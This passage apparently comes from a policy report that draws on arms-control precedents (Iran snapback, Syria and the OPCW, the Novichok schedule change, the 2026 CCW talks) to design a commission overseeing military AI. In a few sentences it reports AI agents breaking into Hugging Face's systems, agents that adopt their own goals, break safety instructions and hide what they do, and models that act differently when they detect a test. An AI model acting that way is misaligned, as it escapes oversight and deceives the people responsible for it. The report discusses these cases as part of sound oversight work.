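The United States was the first party to abandon the deal, in 2018. Iran was still complying at the time, according to IAEA reports, and began to exceed the limits only after American sanctions returned. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would take little further work to enrich to weapons grade and would then be enough for about ten bombs.

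On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote, so the finding may have helped Israel justify the attack but is unlikely to have caused it. The timing still damaged the IAEA, because Iranian officials accused it of preparing the way for the bombing. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

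Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September only four members of the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The procedure worked as designed, but Russia and China declared it invalid. China was also buying most of Iran's exported oil, so the sanctions had much less force than in 2010. They also set back inspections. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA had agreed on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement that autumn.

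### Inspections during a war

Attacks hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that by 19 November the IAEA had still not visited the sites bombed in June 2025. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency, in its report of 13 November, asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections at the other sites.

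Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to a US offer of a reward for nuclear information. When the United States and three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", its ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were confusing cause and effect and blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

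Iran's fear is reasonable, since an inspector's report on what survived would help anyone planning another attack. But the fear also gives Iran a convenient reason to refuse inspections. Iran is still obliged to accept them, and without them nobody outside the country can say where all the uranium is. A state accused of misusing military AI could make the same argument with more force, because inspectors would want to see weapons its army is using in a war.

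### Leaving the treaty

A state can also avoid the consequences of a finding by leaving the treaty. After refusing a special inspection in 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It suspended its notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring for eight years. After that deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

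The IAEA's Board reported North Korea's violation to the Security Council by 31 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Council imposed binding sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. In March 2024 Russia ended the expert panel that tracked violations of those sanctions by vetoing its renewal. Thirteen members had voted to renew it, and China abstained.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They left because they feared an attack by Russia, not to escape a finding of violation. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The United States left the INF Treaty for a similar reason, although Russia was a party to that treaty.

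Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Convention in the same way. A withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only after the war ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected.

A commission can make withdrawal less useful to a violator, for example by continuing its investigation after the state leaves, but it can do little for a government that thinks a rule will make it lose a war. Governments are especially likely to fear this when the rule bans a weapon that a hostile neighbour is free to use. A duty to review and test weapons is easier to comply with, because it slows an army down but lets it keep the weapon.

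### Whether findings matter without force

Syria under Assad is strong evidence for the sceptics. Attacks continued after investigators had named its forces, and the government completed none of the required measures during the three and a half years its vote was suspended. Reuters called the suspension "largely symbolic" but also a political signal. By contrast, the threat of air strikes in 2013 led Syria to give up its declared stockpile within a year.

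But actual force also had a mixed record in Syria. In April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the base from which the jets had flown to Ltamenah. The OPCW's investigators later attributed chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April 2018 to Syrian forces. There were few reports of chemical attacks after a second round of strikes that April, but by then the government had retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less reason to use such weapons.

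In Iran, findings of violation led to sanctions, which helped to produce a deal under which Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, as IAEA inspectors verified. The 2025 bombing severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had. On this evidence, economic pressure following a finding did more than force to make the programme visible to inspectors. The case is not evidence that publicity alone would have worked.

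The findings on Syria also became more useful after the Assad government fell. The OPCW already had a list of unresolved questions and a legal mandate to pursue them, so its teams could begin visiting suspected sites within months. Without the years of reports that had seemed fruitless, the new authorities might have had to start from Assad's false declaration.

Even a permanent member of the Security Council can face consequences, as Russia did when it lost its seat on the OPCW's council. It fell one vote short of the minimum in 2023, TASS reports, and has kept running for the seat since, so it evidently values it. There is no sign that the loss has changed Russia's conduct in Ukraine.

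Findings of violation therefore have some value even without force behind them. They can harm the violator's interests and give other governments a basis for sanctions. But they are unlikely to stop a government that believes it is fighting for survival, which is the situation where military AI will matter most.

### Responses to misuse of military AI

The United States, China and Russia are among the largest developers and users of military AI, and each can veto UN Security Council sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Council members have largely ignored the abstention requirement.

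A permanent member can also protect an ally. In 2011 the IAEA's Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria for secretly building a nuclear reactor, but the Security Council took no action. Referral still has a minor use because, since 2022, a veto has automatically led to a General Assembly debate within ten working days, where the permanent member is expected to defend it publicly.

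According to Wasil and colleagues, responses to confirmed violations are one of the subjects that need more research before states make AI agreements. The assessments in the table are inferences from the precedents.

| Response | Who decides | Needs a Security Council vote? | Likely effect on a permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to correct or remove software | Commission's council | No | Good if the fix is cheap |
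| Published finding | Commission's council | No | Moderate, mainly through allies and buyers |
| Loss of voting rights | Conference | No | Small, and hard to pass |
| Defeat in a council election | Conference | No | Small |
| Loss of technical help | Commission's council | No | Almost none |
| Export controls and national sanctions | Each government | No | Depends on what the state imports |
| Automatic loss of trade benefits | Nobody, unless members vote to stop it | No | Potentially large |
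| Binding UN sanctions or force | Security Council | Yes | None, because of the veto |

Requests to change software would probably succeed more often than requests did with chemical weapons. To comply, Assad's government would have had to admit that it had a secret arsenal, whereas a state with a faulty drone can issue an update and call it routine maintenance. In the case of the market, the council could give the state 30 days to disable the function that picks a new target after the link is lost, and inspectors could then check the hash of the new software. A software request would be useless if the state had ordered the attack deliberately.

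Publicity could also work better if the commission named the product as well as the state. Armies buy many of their drones and targeting programs from foreign companies. Suppose the commission reports that one version of a drone's software attacks new targets without approval. Every other army with that version has a reason to stop using it, and buyers that are parties to Additional Protocol I have a legal duty to review new weapons. The manufacturer could lose orders even if no government imposed a sanction. Naming the product would have less effect on software that a military writes for itself.

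Governments can also impose sanctions without the UN. In 2018 the European Union created a sanctions system for chemical weapons, and in January 2019 it used it against Russian military intelligence officers and Syrian scientists. A similar system for military AI could freeze the assets of officials and companies, or stop exports to a particular military unit. Their supply of advanced chips would give the United States and its allies leverage over China and Russia. China also has leverage, because it makes most of the world's small drones and many of the magnets and motors inside them. Few governments would dare to impose such sanctions on the United States, so enforcement would be uneven.

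#### A snapback without the Security Council

A treaty on military AI could copy the default rule from the Iran deal but leave the decision to its own conference. States in good standing would receive benefits such as simpler export licences for chips, sensors and drone parts. If a state missed the deadline for correcting a serious violation, it would lose these benefits after 30 days unless two thirds of those voting in the conference decided otherwise.

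This rule would make it much easier to withdraw benefits than to suspend voting rights, so it should apply only when the evidence is clear and convincing. A new treaty would also first have to create benefits that states would not want to lose, whereas snapback restored sanctions that already existed, through a procedure Russia and China had agreed to in advance. The United States has little need of other countries' permission to buy chips, and China would be unlikely to trust American licences as a reward. The rule would probably work best on medium-sized powers that import their technology, such as Türkiye or Iran.

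Retaliating in kind is a worse option for violations of a military AI treaty than for violations of a missile limit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by a serious breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. For a limit on the number of missiles, that may restore the balance. But if one side fields drones without human control and the other does the same, more civilians are at risk. The Convention does not allow states to suspend rules that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. A treaty on military AI should state explicitly that its rules on human control belong to that class, and let states retaliate by withholding data or trade.

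#### Rules for leaving

The treaty would also need an exit clause, since a powerful violator may withdraw. A one-year notice period, rather than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would give the commission time to finish most investigations. The withdrawing state should have to explain its reasons. The commission should keep the records it already holds and complete any inquiry into events before the withdrawal. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains responsible for violations it committed as a member.

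It is harder to decide whether a state should be able to leave during a war. If it can, the rules may stop applying when the first serious fighting begins, but without that option some governments will refuse to join, and others may declare a suspension, as Ukraine did. As a compromise, a state at war could be allowed to suspend routine visits to its bases while it continued to keep sealed records and investigate incidents. Inspectors could examine the records after the fighting. That would delay accountability by years in some cases, but it would give a government under attack less reason to withdraw.

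## How periodic review keeps the rules up to date

Governments have less reason to leave a treaty whose rules still fit the weapons their armies use. Under most arms control treaties, the parties update the rules at a review conference, which is open to all of them and held about every five years. The last five reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention combined all ended without an agreed document. But the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also change its technical lists through a quicker procedure, which they used after the Skripal poisoning.

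### What a review conference can change

A review conference can settle how the parties read an existing rule. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or keep biological weapons but does not mention using them, so its parties declared in 1996 that use would also be a violation. A conference can also set a work programme, as in 1986, when the same parties agreed to exchange data every year on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. And it can create new bodies. The Mine Ban Convention's 2014 review created the Committee on Cooperative Compliance, and a CCW review set up the expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016. The CCW review in November 2026, however, gave nobody a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

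A review conference cannot amend the treaty. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the parties (now 65) must first support holding an amendment conference. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it, so a delay in one state's parliament can hold it up.

Amendments to the IAEA's Statute need acceptance by only two thirds of its members, but the 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board of Governors was still far short of that in 2025.

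### The recent record

| Conference | Agreed document? | Main dispute | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT 2010 | Yes, with a 64-point action plan | None that prevented agreement | – |
| CWC 2013 | Yes | None that prevented agreement | – |
| NPT 2015 | No | A conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East | Iran accepted the nuclear deal two months later |
| CWC 2018 | No | Syria and the new power to name perpetrators | The investigation team started work in 2019 |
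| NPT 2022 | No | The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupies | IAEA experts reached the plant within a week |
| CWC 2023 | No | Syria | The last declared chemical weapon was destroyed seven weeks later |
| NPT 2026 | No | Iran | Safeguards obligations stayed in force |

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the latest failure. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks, and the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight in search of agreement. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet never submitted the text for adoption.

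According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft left out the first draft's reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, although Biden and Xi had affirmed that rule only 18 months earlier.

On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Those paragraphs would have introduced structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' own reports. Russia, China and Iran rejected the proposal, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The dispute over Iran therefore also blocked a largely unrelated procedural reform.

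Lack of time does not explain these failures well. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the chair of the 2023 chemical weapons review, Henk Cor van der Kwast, blamed the one-week schedule the parties had set. But according to Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, he announced the failure a day before the end, when there was still time for consultations. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2023) argued that a longer conference would have ended the same way. The NPT review conferences support that view, since they last four weeks and some have still failed.

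A review produces one long document by consensus, so a state that objects to a paragraph about one country can block everything else. In 2023 the parties had agreed or nearly agreed on subjects including industry inspections and cooperation with civil society. They could not formally adopt any of it because Russia and Syria would not accept any reference to Syria's violations.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopt review documents by consensus, but this is a custom and they could vote instead. CBW Events (2023) reported that some states had considered adopting the 2023 review conference's final document by vote. The conference did vote to fill two vice-chair posts, and Lithuania and North Macedonia defeated Russia, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023). Afterwards France read a statement for 71 states regretting the lack of a consensus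 document, and Russia read one for 11, with Palestine joining both. If states had voted on the document along those lines, it would have easily won the two-thirds majority it needed, but Russia and China would probably have ignored it.

Inspections continue after a failed review. The treaty's duties stay in force, the secretariat keeps its mandate, and the annual conference still adopts a budget, by vote if necessary. The Director-General later found the common ground from the 2023 talks useful. But the rules are not updated, which matters more when the technology is changing quickly.

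### How Novichok got onto the list

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed. A second exposure nearby, on 30 June, led to a death. Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so states had no specific duty to declare them. Using one as a weapon was already illegal because, under the convention's annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Adding Novichoks to the schedules would bring them under the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

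The annex can be changed without a formal amendment. The table follows the simplified procedure in Article XV, with dates from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Time limit | Date | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secretariat reports its analysis of the poison | – | 12 April 2018 | 39 |
| Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose a change | None | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
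| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after the proposal | 14 December 2018 | 285 |
| The council recommends it | 90 days after the proposal | 14 January 2019 | 316 |
| Any party may object, and one does | 90 days after the recommendation | By mid-April 2019 | About 406 |
| The conference decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 | 633 |
| The Director-General notifies all parties | None | 10 December 2019 | 646 |
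| The change takes effect | 180 days after the notice | 7 June 2020 | 826 |

Russia objected at first, according to an Associated Press report in TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. It had also filed its own list of chemicals in November 2018, and a state objected to the outcome of the council's discussion of it. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the four governments then held consultations and that Russia submitted a modified text in September 2019. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day, the first time the parties had added chemicals to the schedules.

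The change took 600 days from proposal to effect. Without an objection it would have taken about 360, so the objection added roughly eight months, mostly spent waiting for the annual conference. In return, Russia joined the consensus at a time when it was losing vote after vote over Syria. For chemicals, the added delay seems worth it. The governments had also waited more than seven months before proposing anything, and no procedure could have shortened that wait.

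National paperwork can take even longer. The change took effect for all parties to the convention in June 2020, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, one of the change's sponsors.

### Advisers and extra meetings

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board can give advice without waiting for governments to agree. Three months before the failed 2023 review conference, it recommended that the OPCW monitor AI and machine learning, among other things. It also said that information on the newly listed chemicals was still insufficient. The Director-General supported the board's recommendations, and the conference's failure did not cancel them.

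But the board's reviews can take years. In 2020 it recommended a working group on poisons from living things, such as ricin. The Director-General set up the group in 2021, and it met six times before finishing its work in 2023 with 23 recommendations.

The parties can also meet early. In June 2018, seven months after Russia's last veto, they held a special session that let the OPCW name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The next regular conference was not until November.

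### Five years in AI

If the parties to a treaty on military AI had reviewed its rules in May 2021, they would have done so 18 months before the release of ChatGPT and nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A second review in May 2026 would have ended two months before AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

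The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, estimates that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The last column below applies that rate to the time each route takes.

| Route | Time | Growth in task complexity meanwhile |
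|---|---|---|
| Five-year review | 60 months | 380 to 33,000 times |
| OPCW working group on biological poisons | About 36 months | 35 to 500 times |
| Novichok change, from proposal to effect | 20 months | 7 to 32 times |
| The same procedure without an objection | 12 months | 3 to 8 times |
| Wait for an annual conference | Up to 12 months | Up to 3 to 8 times |
| Special session on naming perpetrators | 7 months | 2 to 3 times |

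The five-year figures assume that the trend will continue, and nobody knows whether it will last that long. The estimate also describes AI in general. A small program that recognises tanks does not become eight times better because a language model can do longer tasks, and military decision-support systems that run on large models will probably change faster than the drones. But even at the slower rate, a five-year review cycle is far too long for any rule that depends on what the software can do.

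What needs regulating can also change. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), finds that the governance problem is moving from AI models to AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. A technical annex that listed approved models would not reflect that shift.

### Three speeds

A treaty could separate its rules by how quickly they go out of date. The following design is an inference from the precedents, mainly the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a broad ban with lists that are easier to change.

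| Layer | What it would contain | Who changes it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Human control, legal review, investigation of incidents, inspectors' access | All parties, by amendment and ratification | Years |
| Technical annexes | Software changes that require a new review, contents of sealed records, types of weapon to register | Council, on expert advice | About 5 months |
| Guidance | Test methods, training, examples of good reviews | Secretariat and its scientific advisers | Every year, or sooner after an incident |

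The advisers would have 30 days to report on a proposed change to the annexes, and the council would have another 30 to adopt it by a majority of those voting. A 90-day objection period would follow. If a party objected, the conference should hold its two-thirds vote online within 60 days, because waiting for the annual meeting was the slowest part of the Novichok case. A contested change would then take seven months.

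The design works well for the case of the drone that struck the market. The principle of human control already covers a weapon that picks a new target after losing contact with its operator, just as the chemical weapons ban covered Novichoks before they were listed. The council could add "retargeting without contact" to the changes that always require a new legal review, and the advisers could publish a way to test for it under jamming.

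Periodic review would also let the council replace the hash function that seals the records if somebody broke it. In 2017, when SHA-1 was still widely used, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Specialists had published a serious weakness in SHA-1 twelve years earlier, so a council with competent advisers would have had plenty of time to replace it.

A faster procedure would help less with models that behave differently when they detect a test. The advisers could warn about this every year, but the council cannot require a reliable test until someone develops one.

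The design fails if the treaty's scope is too narrow. Suppose the treaty covers only autonomous weapons, and armies start letting AI agents plan whole operations while officers approve each strike. No annex could bring those agents under the treaty, because that would be a new obligation, which requires an amendment. The founders would have to write the scope broadly, for example to cover any software that selects or proposes targets.

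States would also fight over which layer a rule belongs to, with opponents of a proposal calling it a matter of principle and supporters calling it technical. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, once a party has objected, the conference also decides this question by the same two-thirds vote. Military AI needs an equivalent rule, or a single state could move any proposal onto the slowest track by calling it a matter of principle.

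The five-year review would still be useful for assessing whether the principles work and whether the scope is right. Its rules of procedure should let the parties vote on each subject separately. The parties would have to agree on this beforehand, because when the United States tried to split the package in 2026, it did so on the final day, when nobody was willing to help.

### Who would advise the council

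*Governing dual-use technologies* concludes that AI may need governing bodies with strong technical expertise of their own. Wasil and colleagues point out that even New START and the Biological Weapons Convention had to adapt to new technologies such as hypersonic weapons and synthetic biology.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can already supply some of that expertise quickly. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach followed in September, about two months after the event. The brief warns that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Anyone who inspects a decision-support system built from such agents needs to know this. The brief also reviews how aviation and medicine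 handle incident reports, and a commission could copy those methods.

However, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain". A General Assembly draft from June 2025 applied this limit only to the resolution, and negotiators extended it to the Panel's work in the draft of 17 July. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, in turn, leaves out civilian AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes this as a clear separation within the UN.

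Separating civilian from military AI makes little technical sense when an army runs its targeting software on a commercial model. But a commission could read the Panel's reports without anyone's permission, and much of their material on general-purpose models would apply to military versions. The reports would not help with sensors, jamming or the accuracy of targeting, and they would include no tests of secret systems because the Panel only analyses existing research.

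The Assembly could widen the mandate when it reviews the Panel's terms in 2027. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, so it may have the votes to do this. But the United States and Russia voted against that resolution, and the United States already objects to the Panel. Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". If the mandate covered weapons, the Panel could lose more support than it gained.

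A separate board for the commission therefore looks better. It could copy the Panel's safeguards: members who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two members of one nationality, and continuous disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure matters most, because many people who understand military AI work for the companies that sell it. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns about this danger. The board would also need some members with security clearances, who would depend on their governments to keep those clearances.

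### Rules that change without ratification

Many governments will object that their parliaments ratify a fixed text, not later additions by a council of 41 states. Armies will worry that their rivals could vote for a new testing rule during a war.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have nevertheless accepted this arrangement. A change to the schedules that passes by a two-thirds vote binds all 193 of them, including those that voted against it, and none can opt out. They accepted this partly because the simplified procedure is limited to the list of chemicals and to administrative or technical matters. It cannot be used to change the definitions that relate only to challenge inspections, the detailed rules for those inspections, or the main rules on confidentiality. A treaty on military AI could likewise exclude from its simplified procedure the rules on inspectors' access to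 bases, the confidentiality of source code and the definition of an autonomous weapon.

That may still not satisfy the largest military powers, since a chemical company can stop making a substance more easily than an army can give up a function its soldiers rely on. Other treaties let individual states stay out:

- Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, the parties add a species to the main lists by a two-thirds vote. The listing takes effect after 90 days, and any party can use that time to exempt itself.
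- Amendments to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the amendments of 2024, and they still came into force for most other countries in September 2025.

An opt-out seems worth including for most annex entries. A state that used it would have to give its reasons in public, follow the previous version of the annex and remain bound by the principles. States should not be able to opt out of the format for sealed records, because inspectors cannot compare records that each army keeps in its own way. The drawback of an opt-out is that the states with the most advanced weapons would use it to avoid the most demanding entries. But under a consensus rule, those states would block the entries for everyone. An opt-out would leave the other parties bound and show buyers which manufacturers' governments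 had refused.

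## How a commission for military AI could be created

Annexes, elected seats and opt-outs all need a treaty, and governments have not begun to negotiate one on military AI. They came closest on 21 November 2026, when the parties to the CCW decided to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

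The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, chaired by Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia raised similar objections in 2024, and the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). In 2025, the parties skipped the general debate and met for only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

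In 2026 the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document records that they could not formally review how the convention was working, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They spent their effort on the next mandate for the expert group on autonomous weapons. The Japanese news site compares the proposals with the result:

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
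|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

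The plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what then happened to its wording:

1. **Thursday evening.** Square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. **Friday afternoon.** The protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
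3. **Friday night.** After several concessions by the treaty's supporters, it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The text was now to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the 2:00 version, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Who objected to what is less certain than the result, because the talks were closed and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The final document does not name the objectors.

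The CCW's expert group faces bigger obstacles than the word "elaborate". Russia itself sponsored a 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in December 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, and it could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The CCW's group does not know whether it is writing a treaty, and it must recommend by consensus what legal form its text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties would then also have to agree by consensus, so an opponent will have two chances to block a binding protocol.

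The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Earlier mandates give the Swiss view some support. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They now want the instrument itself, though it took five years to get this far.

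The group has little time for the work. It will meet for ten days in 2027, on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and for another ten days in 2028. The seven states wanted more than 20 days in 2027 alone. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700, and the convention's support unit will get one more full-time employee.

This mandate does not call for an oversight commission, but it covers measures that would help states implement humanitarian law, which might include a regular meeting or a reporting duty. This reading is an inference from the wording, and any state could reject it.

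### What the votes show

Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. In September 2025, 42 states had declared the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The figures measure somewhat different things, since being open to a treaty takes less commitment than asking for one. Still, Human Rights Watch also said support had reached a record by September 2026.

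The General Assembly votes by majority, so it gives a better picture of how isolated the opponents are. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* takes its title from the result. The committee has voted on this subject every autumn since 2023:

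| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

Total support has barely changed in three years, but the United States has moved from supporting these resolutions to opposing them. In 2026 Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against, and China abstained. The later resolutions call more strongly for negotiations, so a similar number of votes probably represents firmer support.

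The Assembly's separate resolution on AI in the military domain had passed by a similar margin in December 2025. With a majority that large, the Assembly can recommend negotiations on targeting software as well as on autonomous weapons, but it cannot make any government take part.

### Why governments disagree

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best because states could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under the American timetable, a report would have gone to the next review conference, in 2031.

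Amending a treaty can take many years, which is an argument for putting technical detail in an annex that is easy to change. But slow amendment does not justify making it voluntary to keep human control or to investigate an attack that went wrong.

Russia holds that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. According to Jurist, it has also argued in a working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners attribute Russia's conduct to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. The same motive is plausible for the United States and for Israel, which CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists among the arms producers that opposed stronger language.

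China's position is less clear. It has said for years that it could support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and in 2022 it listed five characteristics that define them. Among other things, such a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn to do more than its makers expected. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China could accept the ban without giving up much. Its abstention in October fits this approach, because China avoided joining the opponents without committing itself to the treaty that the supporters want.

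Supporters say the laws of war were not written for decisions by machines. The seven states behind the most ambitious proposal argued that negotiators should settle the remaining questions instead of repeating the discussion. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to start in 2026.

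Japan made the best case for patience in a statement to the UN in 2024. It wanted "effective rules" that included the countries with the most advanced technology, and doubted that a binding text would achieve this. If Japan joined a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea, it would accept limits that its neighbours do not. But waiting for those neighbours lets them delay the rules indefinitely at no disadvantage to themselves.

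### Three earlier attempts to found a body

#### The biological weapons protocol

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began work on a protocol to give it the inspectors it lacked. By spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. It provided for a conference, an elected executive council and a technical secretariat, much like the OPCW's. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to them, and investigators could have looked into suspected violations.

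The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, after six and a half years of negotiation. It said the protocol would not improve its ability to catch cheats, and that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. On the last day of the review conference that December, it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. Other governments also had doubts about the draft, but they could let the United States take the blame.

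The convention has gone a quarter of a century without the body its parties had almost finished designing. The parties created a small support unit in 2006. In 2022 they set up a working group that could discuss compliance and verification again, but the group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025.

Both American objections would apply with more force to military AI, since software is easier to hide than a fermenter and armies guard it more closely. Negotiators should expect to hear them again and would need to answer them early, perhaps by running trial inspections as Britain did.

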